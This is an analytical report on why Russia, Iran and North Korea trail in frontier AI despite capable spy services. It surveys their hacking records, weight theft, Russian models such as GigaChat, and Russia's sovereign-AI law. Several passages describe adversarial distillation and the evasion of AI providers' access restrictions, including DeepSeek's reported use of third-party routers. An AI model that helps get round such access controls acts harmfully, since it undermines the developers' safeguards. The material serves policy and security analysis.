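# Why Russia, Iran and North Korea Lag in Frontier AI Despite Strong Espionage Services

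## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Russia, Iran and North Korea have intelligence services that other governments fear and long records of breaking into foreign computer networks. None has produced a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance in the world at a given date. As of December 2026, American companies make the strongest models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Most of Russia's own models are adaptations of a Chinese one, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

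If theft is a shortcut to the frontier, as some American writing on AI security assumes, it is odd that Russia, Iran and North Korea lag so far behind. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the American lead depends on protecting breakthroughs from theft, above all the models that companies have built but not released. The article is concerned with theft by China, but if theft were enough by itself, it should work for other capable thieves too, and these three states are the obvious cases to check.

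A country can have plenty of AI without having a frontier model. T2COM's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), a US Army brief, lists AI-enabled munitions, automated targeting and electronic warfare among the systems Russia has used in Ukraine, some of them with Chinese components, alongside Iranian drones. A drone can pick out a tank without a model that can also write software and prove theorems. This report is about why Russia, Iran and North Korea lag in developing that more general kind of model.

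### Who leads in December 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models from the past two and a half years on a single scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models with a score of 368. Anthropic had released it on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its main rivals are about as new. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, calling it a "new frontier model" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon as its strongest model on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). The order among the three companies depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

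Open-weight models rank behind these. Their developers have published the numbers that make them work, so anyone can download and run them. The best on Raschka's scale is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trails by 177 days.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap between open and closed models at four months in the first part of 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a gap of six to seven months on cyber skills alone. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because some developers tune their models to the tests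 they can see. "Some months behind" therefore covers a range from about three to ten months.

The definition of a frontier model as "near the best" is more useful if "near" includes models a few months behind the leaders. That reading includes China but still excludes Russia, Iran and North Korea. A strict reading would exclude China too, putting it in the same group as North Korea. By Epoch AI's count, every model at the very top of its capability index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. A broader count shows the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* adds one each for Canada, France and the UK, and mentions none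 from Russia, Iran or North Korea.

### What goes into a frontier model

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever has them can run a copy of the model. A model with a trillion weights, the size Epoch AI lists for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. That fits on an ordinary disk, which is one reason people worry about theft.

Training finds good values for a model's weights, usually starting from random ones. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a program adjusts each weight to make that prediction slightly more accurate. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds reward useful answers, working code or correct proofs. Inference, which comes after training, is running the finished weights on a computer to answer a user's question.

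Training and running a model both need compute, the processing power that developers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its flagship model in 2023. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations every second would take about 665 years to do this, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips. Generating a single answer takes a tiny fraction of that compute. A state that could never train such a model might therefore still run one, at least for a small number of users.

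A model's quality depends on methods and data as well as compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, little more than a quarter of GPT-4's figure. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, and the original GPT-4 scores 126. The compute estimates are rough, but the difference between them is far too large to be estimation error. Methods and data improved in the three years between the two models, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists both, alongside compute, as the drivers of progress.

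Many of the methods are in published papers, but others are algorithmic secrets, unpublished techniques that let a developer get more capability from the same compute. Developers also guard their training data, even when they release their models' weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Someone who downloads one of these models gets the trained weights but not the instructions for training a successor.

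Frontier AI also depends on experienced engineers. Large training runs go wrong in ways that no paper describes, and engineers learn to fix them by fixing others. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot get from documents. Developers also need money for salaries, electricity and the many experiments that lead nowhere. The term "AI ecosystem" usually refers to the chips, data centres, researchers, firms, investors and customers that together produce AI models.

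A developer can also copy some of a rival model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training examples. Companies routinely do this with their own models. When a competitor does it against the owner's wishes, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls it adversarial distillation, and points out that it bypasses the defences American firms have built around their weights. According to a disclosure quoted by Just Security, employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote code to harvest the outputs of American models and used third-party routers to evade OpenAI's access restrictions. The copier saves compute because the American company's chips generate the examples, but it must still train a model on them.

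### The argument in five steps

The case for thinking that theft does not explain who reaches the frontier runs like this:

1. Russia, Iran and North Korea are able to steal well-guarded secrets.
2. None of them has a frontier model.
3. So the ability to steal is not sufficient for having one.
4. So something else limits these states.
5. That something is a shortage of compute, talent, capital and absorptive capacity, which is the ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge from outside, and which depends on what one already knows and does.

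The first three steps are hard to refute because they claim very little. The claim that good spies are enough to bring a country to the frontier is a general one, so a single country with good spies and no frontier model refutes it. Theft may still help a great deal. It may save a strong developer months of work, and it could be decisive for a country that was already close to the frontier.

Step 1 also has a gap, because a state can be good at stealing from ministries, banks and arms makers without ever having stolen an AI company's model weights. If none of the three states has ever held stolen frontier weights, their record shows that general skill at espionage does not bring frontier AI with it. It does not show what they would do with the weights if they had them, which is what American officials worry about.

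Published weights partly fill the gap. A developer in Moscow can download a model about three months behind the best without any espionage. bne IntelliNews reports that Yandex, the Russian search company, started one of its models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and told users that this cut the training time by an order of magnitude. Yandex got a usable Russian product but did not reach the frontier. This supports step 4, whether or not Russian intelligence ever tried to steal from an AI company. The evidence is imperfect because published models are already somewhat behind the frontier when a borrower gets them.

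Step 4 is weaker than it looks. The "something else" could simply be a decision not to bother with AI theft, which the first three steps don't rule out. A sceptic could also reject step 2 on the ground that one of these states may be hiding a frontier model, and neither possibility is absurd.

Step 5 goes much further because it names causes, which three failures alone cannot establish. A country that lacks chips usually lacks money and researchers too, so a simple comparison will not show which shortage is holding it back. Some of the competing explanations also overlap. Sanctions keep advanced chips out of Russia, so blaming sanctions partly means blaming a lack of compute. Support for step 5 has to come from how each input works and from China, which has both capable spies and a large AI industry.

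### Using, matching and keeping up

"Benefiting from theft" can mean at least three things, and the five steps are not equally good against all of them.

The most modest is using a stolen model, which takes the weights, enough chips for inference and a few competent engineers. Banerjee, in a short post on why anyone would steal weights, notes that the thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then use it for mass surveillance or weapons. The owner might never learn of it. *Geopolitical Considerations*, by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, notes that American developers cannot tell when or how foreign actors use open-weight models, because those actors can run them on their own machines. The same is true of stolen weights on a closed network. The absence of a Russian or North Korean frontier model is therefore almost no evidence against either state using someone else's.

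Matching the frontier once is harder. A thief who copied the world's best model would match the frontier that day, though with few chips the thief could run far fewer copies of it. Because the copied weights are fixed, the model would then fall one more day behind every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not got worse. It is also hard to tell when a model has matched the frontier. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* puts DeepSeek-R1 briefly level with the top American model in February 2025, while Raschka puts the same model 130 days behind at its release.

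To stay near the frontier as it moves, a state must either steal models repeatedly or learn to build them. Repeated theft is risky. Banerjee suspects that a thief might get only one chance, since companies would tighten their security afterwards, but allows that there might be many. Learning to build from stolen weights is no easier, because they reveal the model's architecture and not much else. The lack of a frontier model counts most strongly against the idea that a state is keeping up through theft, because keeping up would require large data centres and a steady supply of new models, which are much harder to hide than a copied file.

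Banerjee does describe one case in which using a model could lead to keeping up. Suppose a company has an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster, and a thief steals it. The thief could use it for AI research and might get further than its own scientists would have alone. This is the best reason to doubt that the three senses will remain as distinct as they are now. Even then, the thief would need chips to run the experiments.

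## What the three intelligence services have stolen and tried to steal

Russia has three services that steal secrets abroad. The SVR is its civilian foreign intelligence service and the GRU its military one. The FSB mainly handles security inside Russia, but it also hacks foreign governments and companies. Iran uses the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, and the Ministry of Intelligence. North Korea relies mostly on the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which answers directly to Kim Jong Un. According to *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), the bureau was formed in a 2009 merger of older agencies and is now called the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau.

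The orders these services receive are secret, so what they have stolen is the best public evidence of what their governments want and whether that has ever included AI.

### Political and military secrets

In 2020 the SVR broke into nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies, most of them customers of the software company SolarWinds. It read officials' emails for months before a security company noticed. In May 2023 the FBI shut down an FSB spying tool that US officials said the service had used for nearly 20 years to steal documents from NATO governments and other targets.

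Intelligence services sometimes steal documents in order to publish them. In 2016 the GRU took tens of thousands of emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, then leaked them. In 2024 US prosecutors charged three IRGC members with stealing papers from Donald Trump's campaign and offering them to journalists.

According to a US indictment, two FSB officers also directed the theft of data on at least 500 million accounts from Yahoo, a large American technology company, in 2014. They wanted to read the email of Russian journalists and of US and Russian officials, and were interested in Yahoo's own technology mainly as a way to do that.

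Iran and North Korea spend much of their effort on people they regard as enemies of the regime. North Korea's secret police, which the regime renamed the National Intelligence Agency in June 2026, have their own hackers. Clifford and colleagues say these hackers mainly target defectors and South Korean activists. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reports that Iranian hackers went after human rights activists during the protests of January 2026.

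### Sabotage

The GRU cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015. In June 2017 it released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data at Ukrainian organisations and then spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

North Korean hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, and in 2017 they released WannaCry, which locked machines in some 150 countries. Iran's intelligence ministry disrupted Albanian government services in July 2022, and Albania broke off diplomatic relations in response. During Iran's war with the United States and Israel in 2026, a hacking group deleted databases at Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service. Recorded Future thinks the group is probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry. Another group, backed by the IRGC, programmed an Israeli industrial refrigeration system to fail.

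Sabotage is weak evidence that a service could steal an AI model, because the attacker has to get in but doesn't have to carry anything out or stay hidden afterwards. The long SVR and FSB operations are better evidence, because the spies removed documents over months or years without the owners noticing.

### Weapons designs and research

All three states also steal technology, usually for weapons. In July 2024 the American, British and South Korean governments warned that a group inside North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau was collecting designs for tanks, submarines, fighter aircraft and missiles, and information on uranium processing. US prosecutors alleged in 2020 that hackers working for Iran's IRGC had spent several years stealing from aerospace and satellite companies.

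Iran's largest known theft was from universities. In March 2018 the United States charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of research from 144 American universities and 176 in other countries, much of it for the IRGC. That is about 30 times the size of a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight, so the IRGC's contractors can clearly move as much data as such a model contains. But they collected the research over more than four years, taking roughly a tenth of a terabyte from each university, and universities are much easier to steal from than a company guarding its most valuable file.

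Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has a legal duty to help with technology, because a 1996 law lists the country's economic development and its scientific and technical progress among the purposes of foreign intelligence. AI fits those purposes, but the law is too general to show that anyone ordered the SVR to steal an AI model. The SVR can turn to a new scientific subject quickly when the government cares about it. In July 2020, a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain, the United States and Canada accused its hackers of trying to steal vaccine research.

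KCSI, an intelligence studies centre at King's College London, argues that sanctions have pushed Russia back to the technology theft it practised in the Cold War. In one example from chipmaking, a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison in July 2025 for sending documents from two former employers to a contact in Russia. The employers were NXP, a chipmaker, and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips.

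South Korea's intelligence agency said in March 2024 that North Korean hackers had also stolen design drawings and photographs of facilities from two makers of chip equipment. The agency suspected that the North wanted to produce its own chips for satellites and missiles. The evidence for Iran is thinner and more recent. In February 2026, US prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing processor secrets from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran. These cases concern chips rather than AI models, but they show that people are taking the technology behind AI to all three countries.

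North Korea's orders to its hackers are a little easier to guess than Russia's or Iran's because they follow Kim's speeches. Clifford and colleagues observe that hacking units quickly move to new subjects after Kim sets priorities at party meetings. In 2018, for example, Kim announced a shift in focus from the military to the economy, and cryptocurrency thefts rose.

According to one report, Daily NK's *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* (2025), Kim ordered the bureau in late February 2025 to set up a unit called Research Center 227, initially with about 90 computer experts. Its tasks include defeating security systems, hacking financial assets and developing "AI-based information theft technologies". The experts would build hacking tools for others to use rather than go abroad themselves. If the report is right, the bureau's interest is in using AI for theft rather than in stealing AI itself.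 The report relies on a single anonymous source inside North Korea, so it should not carry much weight.

### Money

North Korea is unusual in using its intelligence service to raise money. Clifford and colleagues write that its hackers moved from spying and sabotage to robbing banks, and then cryptocurrency exchanges, after about 2014. They list the 2016 theft of $101 million from Bangladesh's central bank among the early successes. Almost every North Korean hacking group now steals money, including those whose main job is espionage, probably because they have to pay for their own operations.

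North Korea's thefts of digital assets have grown sharply. Its hackers stole $2.02 billion in 2025, 51% more than the year before, according to *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026). Of that, $1.46 billion came from a single exchange, Bybit. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, puts the total for 2026 at $7.4 billion as of 30 October. That is well over half of the $12.8 billion the company has counted since 2017.

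One theft accounts for most of the jump. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on or about 29 October, and that the FBI blamed North Korea within days. TRM Labs puts the loss at $6.36 billion, about 86% of the year's total. Without it, North Korea would have stolen less in 2026 than in 2025. The regime will not be able to spend all of the money, because the operators of one network and companies that issue some of the stolen currencies froze nearly $2.7 billion.

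American officials say North Korea spends the stolen money on nuclear weapons and missiles. The thefts are good evidence of skill, because cryptocurrency exchanges know that North Korea targets them and have good reason to defend themselves. They also suggest that the country's best hackers spend their time robbing exchanges. A team that can take $6 billion from an exchange would have less time for such thefts if it tried to steal a language model.

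### North Korean IT workers

North Korea also gets its people inside foreign companies by having them apply for jobs. Thousands of men trained in software development work from China, Russia and elsewhere under stolen or borrowed identities, mostly American. They take remote technology jobs, often do the work they were hired for, and send most of their salary home. Accomplices in the United States receive their employers' laptops and keep them running so that the workers appear to be in the country. Gerut cites a UN estimate that the scheme earns between $250 million and $600 million a year.

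Christina Chapman, an American accomplice who kept more than 90 such laptops at home, helped North Koreans get into more than 300 US organisations and earn over $17 million, NBC News reports. She was sentenced to more than eight years in prison. An FBI official disclosed in July 2026 that a North Korean had also done remote contract work inside a federal agency, according to Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*.

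Salaries are the main purpose, but a company login also gives workers access to internal documents. Clifford and colleagues found workers searching these documents at their employers and at client companies where the employers had placed them as consultants. Some pass what they find to North Korea's hackers. But the choice of employer seems largely a matter of chance. The workers apply wherever they see an opening, and an investigator whom Gerut interviewed called the operation "high tempo, low sophistication".

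North Korea's IT worker scheme has already reached AI companies by chance. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that between January and April 2024 someone in the scheme had accessed files, including export-controlled technical data, at a California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes how a suspected North Korean applied to the security company in June 2025 for a job as an AI architect, using a false identity and a résumé written by AI. Nisos detected the fraud during the hiring process.

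The contractor is the closest confirmed case, but it is still quite different from a company that trains frontier models. An ordinary remote programmer at such a company might see source code and internal discussions of methods, which could be very valuable, without having access to the model weights.

### Attempts on AI companies

No widely reported case shows Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing the weights of a frontier model. The closest public cases involve companies and people connected to the models.

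The closest Russia is known to have come to stealing frontier AI secrets is its hacking of Microsoft, which for years supplied most of the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. The SVR has been inside Microsoft's network at least twice. During the SolarWinds operation it downloaded some of the company's source code. It returned in late 2023, read senior executives' email and later reached more source code. According to Microsoft, the hackers were at first looking for what the company knew about them. Microsoft reported no loss of model weights. The company was an excellent target for a service seeking AI secrets, but the only aim anyone has described publicly is counter-intelligence.

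In June 2025, hackers whom Recorded Future links to a long-running Iranian espionage group sent messages to individual Israeli specialists in technology and cybersecurity. Israel and Iran were at war that month, so the hackers may have targeted these people for reasons unrelated to language models.

Russian and Iranian services use AI in their hacking. Anthropic disrupted a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to Otto (2026) in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. But a service doesn't need to steal a model for this if it can open an account with an AI company or download a free model.

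China's record looks different. OpenAI said in October 2024 that a suspected Chinese group had tried and failed to break into its employees' email. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. The largest accusation came in September 2026, when a joint advisory on distillation from America's NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other firms of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms took the models' answers rather than their weights, and as AI developers they can use those answers directly. Russia has few companies that could do the same, and North Korea may have none.

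China also ranks first in figures for the whole technology sector. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, found that China-linked groups made more than 58% of state-sponsored "targeted" intrusions into the sector from April 2025 to March 2026, which leaves less than 42% for all other states combined. The sector includes hardware, semiconductors, software and IT consulting, as TechInformed explains.

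CrowdStrike also attributes 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions, in which a person is at work inside the victim's systems, to North Korea's IT workers. The 58% and 47% add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same total and do not show how China ranks against North Korea. Perhaps CrowdStrike counts a worker who applies for any available job as an interactive intruder but not a targeted one, which would fit what else is known about the scheme.

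CrowdStrike interprets China's share as an effort to steal AI that the country cannot build fast enough. That may be right, but a break-in at an IT consultancy could have many purposes, and CrowdStrike's announcement of the findings gave no separate figure for AI developers, nor any for Russia or Iran. The numbers suggest that China spies on technology companies more than its rivals do, but they don't measure how often anyone has tried to steal a model.

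It is also possible that serious attempts are only now beginning. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission in April that until recently even China had limited reasons to steal AI. Since then, according to Lohn, the best models had become useful for finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from general release, so a foreign government that wanted to know what it could do would have to steal it. AI companies had also built up lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable to any hacking service. Lohn was speaking only of China, but these reasons apply just as well to the GRU. If they are as new as Lohn suggests, the lack of cases from before 2026 is not very surprising.

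### Why some thefts stay hidden

Nearly all of this information comes from victims, prosecutors and security companies, and each has reasons to report some thefts and not others. Victims may prefer to keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and the public learned of it only when *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual and did not tell the FBI. Prosecutors bring charges when they can name a suspect and are willing to reveal how they know. Security companies mainly see their own customers' networks, and they sell protection against the threats they describe.

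Some crimes are much easier to notice than others. When hackers robbed Bybit, most of the money left in about 20 minutes, on public ledgers, and the company was $1.5 billion poorer. Someone who copies a file of model weights leaves the original in place. The public record therefore probably makes these services look more interested in money and sabotage, and less interested in quiet theft, than they are. Even a theft that the owner discovers can take years to become public, as with Yahoo's 2014 break-in, which the company disclosed in September 2016.

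The AI companies' defences might not have stopped a theft. The research institute RAND has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, explains that a company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. The SVR, the GRU and the Reconnaissance General Bureau all have many such hackers. It is less clear that Iran does, because its best-known thefts were from universities, political campaigns and contractors, which are easier targets than even a level 3 frontier developer.

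## The models each country has built or borrowed

A country can get a language model by training one from scratch, adapting a foreign model, or using a foreign model unchanged. Russia does all three. Iran mostly adapts foreign models or uses them unchanged, and North Korea has shown no sign of training a large model. As far as anyone has shown, none of them needed to steal weights, because Chinese and American companies publish models that anyone can download.

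The models a country's developers trained themselves are a better measure of how far behind it is than those they adapted from foreign models. A Russian chatbot that starts from Alibaba's Qwen may be very good, but much of the credit belongs to Alibaba.

### GigaChat

The largest of these is GigaChat, from Sber (also known as Sberbank), a state-controlled bank and Russia's biggest lender. Sber launched it in April 2023 and has since published the weights of several versions. *GigaChat Family* (2025), the developers' paper, describes mixture-of-experts models designed specifically for Russian. Such a model contains many small networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them on each token, so it takes much less computation to run than its size suggests.

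According to the developers' notes on *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*, the model has about 702 billion weights and uses about 36 billion of them for each token. Sber says the published design of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, inspired its own, but that it trained the model "from scratch on our own corpus", which is the expensive part of the work.

Some outside evidence supports this. According to bne IntelliNews, the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta Europe* tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Qwen. Sber also publishes snapshots of its models from partway through training, which a company that had only modified a Chinese model would struggle to produce.

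Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on 6 July 2026 (CNews, *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, 2026). Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, lists 432 billion weights, about 40% fewer than the previous flagship, with 28 billion active at a time. The main change was to attention, the part of a model that relates each new token to the text before it. Ordinary attention needs more memory and arithmetic as the text gets longer. Sber used a kind that needs less of both in some layers, which cut the memory per token to about a quarter. The new model is smaller but averaged 60.1 on Sber's 15 tests, against 46.2 for its predecessor.

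GigaChat 4 followed on 26 November 2026. *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026) reports that it has 708 billion weights, about 41 billion of them active, and can take in about a million tokens at once, four times as many as before. It has the same mixture-of-experts layout as DeepSeek V3, in which each specialised layer uses eight of 256 experts plus one that is always on. It also uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects the most relevant parts of a long text instead of going through all of it each time. Experts estimated that development cost 4 to 6 billion roubles (roughly $50 million to $70 million), according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026).

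Sber planned to train GigaChat 4 on about 20 trillion tokens, up from about 11 trillion. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for every token. For GigaChat 4 that gives:

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released ten months earlier, and a little under a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4. The rule leaves out later rounds of training and failed experiments, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the result suggests that Sber can now do a training run about as large as one a leading Chinese company managed at the start of the year.

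### How far behind GigaChat is

In September 2026 Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the lag would persist, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. He attributed the lag to compute, since a developer with more chips can try more ideas at once and so finds the good ones sooner. In other respects he considered Russian models as good as Chinese ones. Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026) reports that he also thought China was about six months behind the United States. Together, these estimates put Russia about a year behind the American leaders.

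Gref runs Sber, which makes GigaChat, and would probably rather blame a shortage of chips than his engineers, so the estimate needs checking. The July model card gives it some support. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1, close to the 61.0 that Sber measured for DeepSeek V3.2, a model then about seven months old. The two were almost level on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software (42.6% against 44.8%). GigaChat did much worse on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests whether a model can do jobs through a computer's command line (13.5% against 29.2%).

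However, Sber chose which model to compare GigaChat with. It left DeepSeek's V4 out of its comparison of finished models, the ones people use, even though V4 Flash was already available in July. Sber did compare the two companies' base models, meaning the raw models before later rounds of training. GigaChat's scored slightly higher than V4 Flash's on general knowledge and clearly higher on programming, but V4 Flash is a much smaller model.

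In September Sber added a version that reasons at length before it answers. Dexter (2026), in *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini*, billed it as Russia's answer to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI o4-mini, which were by then about a year and a half old. The headline suggests what the Russian technology press thought was a fair comparison, though it doesn't measure how well the model performs.

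GigaChat 4 looks considerably stronger. According to Antipov, it scored 71.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ahead of DeepSeek 4.1 at 61.8% and almost level with GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. It trailed the latest large model from the French company Mistral, which scored 77.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GigaChat 4 scored 23.9%, while DeepSeek 4.1 scored 43.4%. Sber may have put most of its effort into programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, and less into the broad knowledge the exam requires.

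Comparing GigaChat 4 with older American models gives a rough idea of how far it trails the frontier. It scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the same score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its result on Humanity's Last Exam is close to the roughly 25% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 without tools in August 2025. That puts GigaChat 4 about 12 months behind on the first test and 15 months behind on the second.

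These figures are less exact than they look. Sber reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 42.6% for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in its July model card and 64.7% in its November report. Perhaps Sber used different testing software, or tested the reasoning version the second time. Either way, the 22-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between rival models. SWE-bench's questions are also public, and Epoch AI's work on open models suggests that lags look shorter on public tests than on private ones.

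Evidence on earlier versions is less favorable. According to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), the version Sber submitted in March 2026 ranked 22nd on MERA, a Russian-language benchmark where GigaChat might be expected to do well. *Novaya Gazeta Europe* also found that GigaChat failed at fairly basic tasks. Both results predate GigaChat 4. Sber says the new model is among the leading open models, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк представил новую языковую модель GigaChat 4* (2026), but outsiders had had little time to test it by 5 December, nine days after its release.

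On this evidence, Gref's six-month figure is believable for programming but probably too short for general knowledge. Russia's best domestic model is a year or somewhat more behind the best American ones. That is too far behind to count as a frontier model, but much closer than a country with no serious AI developers could get.

### Russian models that start from Qwen

Yandex used to train large models from scratch too. In June 2022 it published YaLM 100B, a model with 100 billion weights that it had trained for 65 days on 800 American A100 chips. Few companies had released a model as large. The United States barred sales of A100s to Russia later that year.

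Yandex's more recent flagships start from Chinese weights. The company has acknowledged using Qwen-2.5-32B for one model and Qwen3-235B for Alice AI, its current assistant. It says it trained YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch in early 2025, but that model has only eight billion weights, about a fiftieth as many as GigaChat 3.5 Ultra.

Other Russian companies have taken the same route. The table combines the developers' own statements with the results of the *Novaya Gazeta Europe* tests.

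| Model | Developer | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Sber | Sber's own |
| Alice AI | Yandex | Qwen3-235B |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank, a bank | Qwen3-32B |
| Cotype | MTS, a mobile operator | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| BerryLM | Wildberries, an online retailer | Qwen, version unknown |

The age of its starting weights shows roughly how far an adapted model lags. Alibaba released Qwen-2.5 in September 2024, and Yandex released YandexGPT 5 Pro, built on those weights, in February 2025. Qwen3 came out in April 2025 and Alice AI in October. Yandex therefore took five or six months to turn a Chinese model into a Russian product, and Qwen was itself some months behind the American leaders. Yandex's additional training can make the model better at Russian and at the tasks its customers care about, but it is much less likely to make up for half a year of general progress.

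Adapting a foreign model saves most of the cost of training, and many companies outside Russia do it too, so it isn't a sign of incompetence. But it leaves the developer dependent on the next Chinese release. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Yandex would have to go back to training large models from scratch or find another supplier.

Many Russian companies skip the adaptation and use Chinese models directly. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), citing the newspaper *Kommersant*, reports that customers of MTS's cloud service used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. It also reports that on the developer platform run by Yandex, one of Russia's two main AI companies, foreign models accounted for at least 42% of tokens, including 21.2% for Qwen, 13.5% for DeepSeek and 7.5%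 for OpenAI's open models.

Russian users can therefore be closer to the frontier than Russian developers. A company in Moscow can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best model, whereas GigaChat is about a year behind. Sber and Yandex both admit to the gap. BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) reports that Gref called developing AI in Russia very difficult in present conditions, and that Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, agreed.

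### What Russian law means by a "sovereign" model

Russian politicians have been more optimistic. When Sergey Boyarsky, head of the Duma's committee on information policy, presented a new AI law in July 2026, he described a race between China, the United States and Russia. Yet the law allows models that start from foreign weights.

Vladimir Putin signed a law on AI models on 26 July, and it took effect on 1 September. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, the law covers models with at least a billion weights and creates two official labels. To call a model "sovereign", a Russian developer must control it throughout its life and be able to reproduce it fully. The "national" label is easier to get because the developer may use foreign components with an open licence. Under either label, the developer must generate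 answers and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. Stricter rules on which large models qualify will follow in March 2027.

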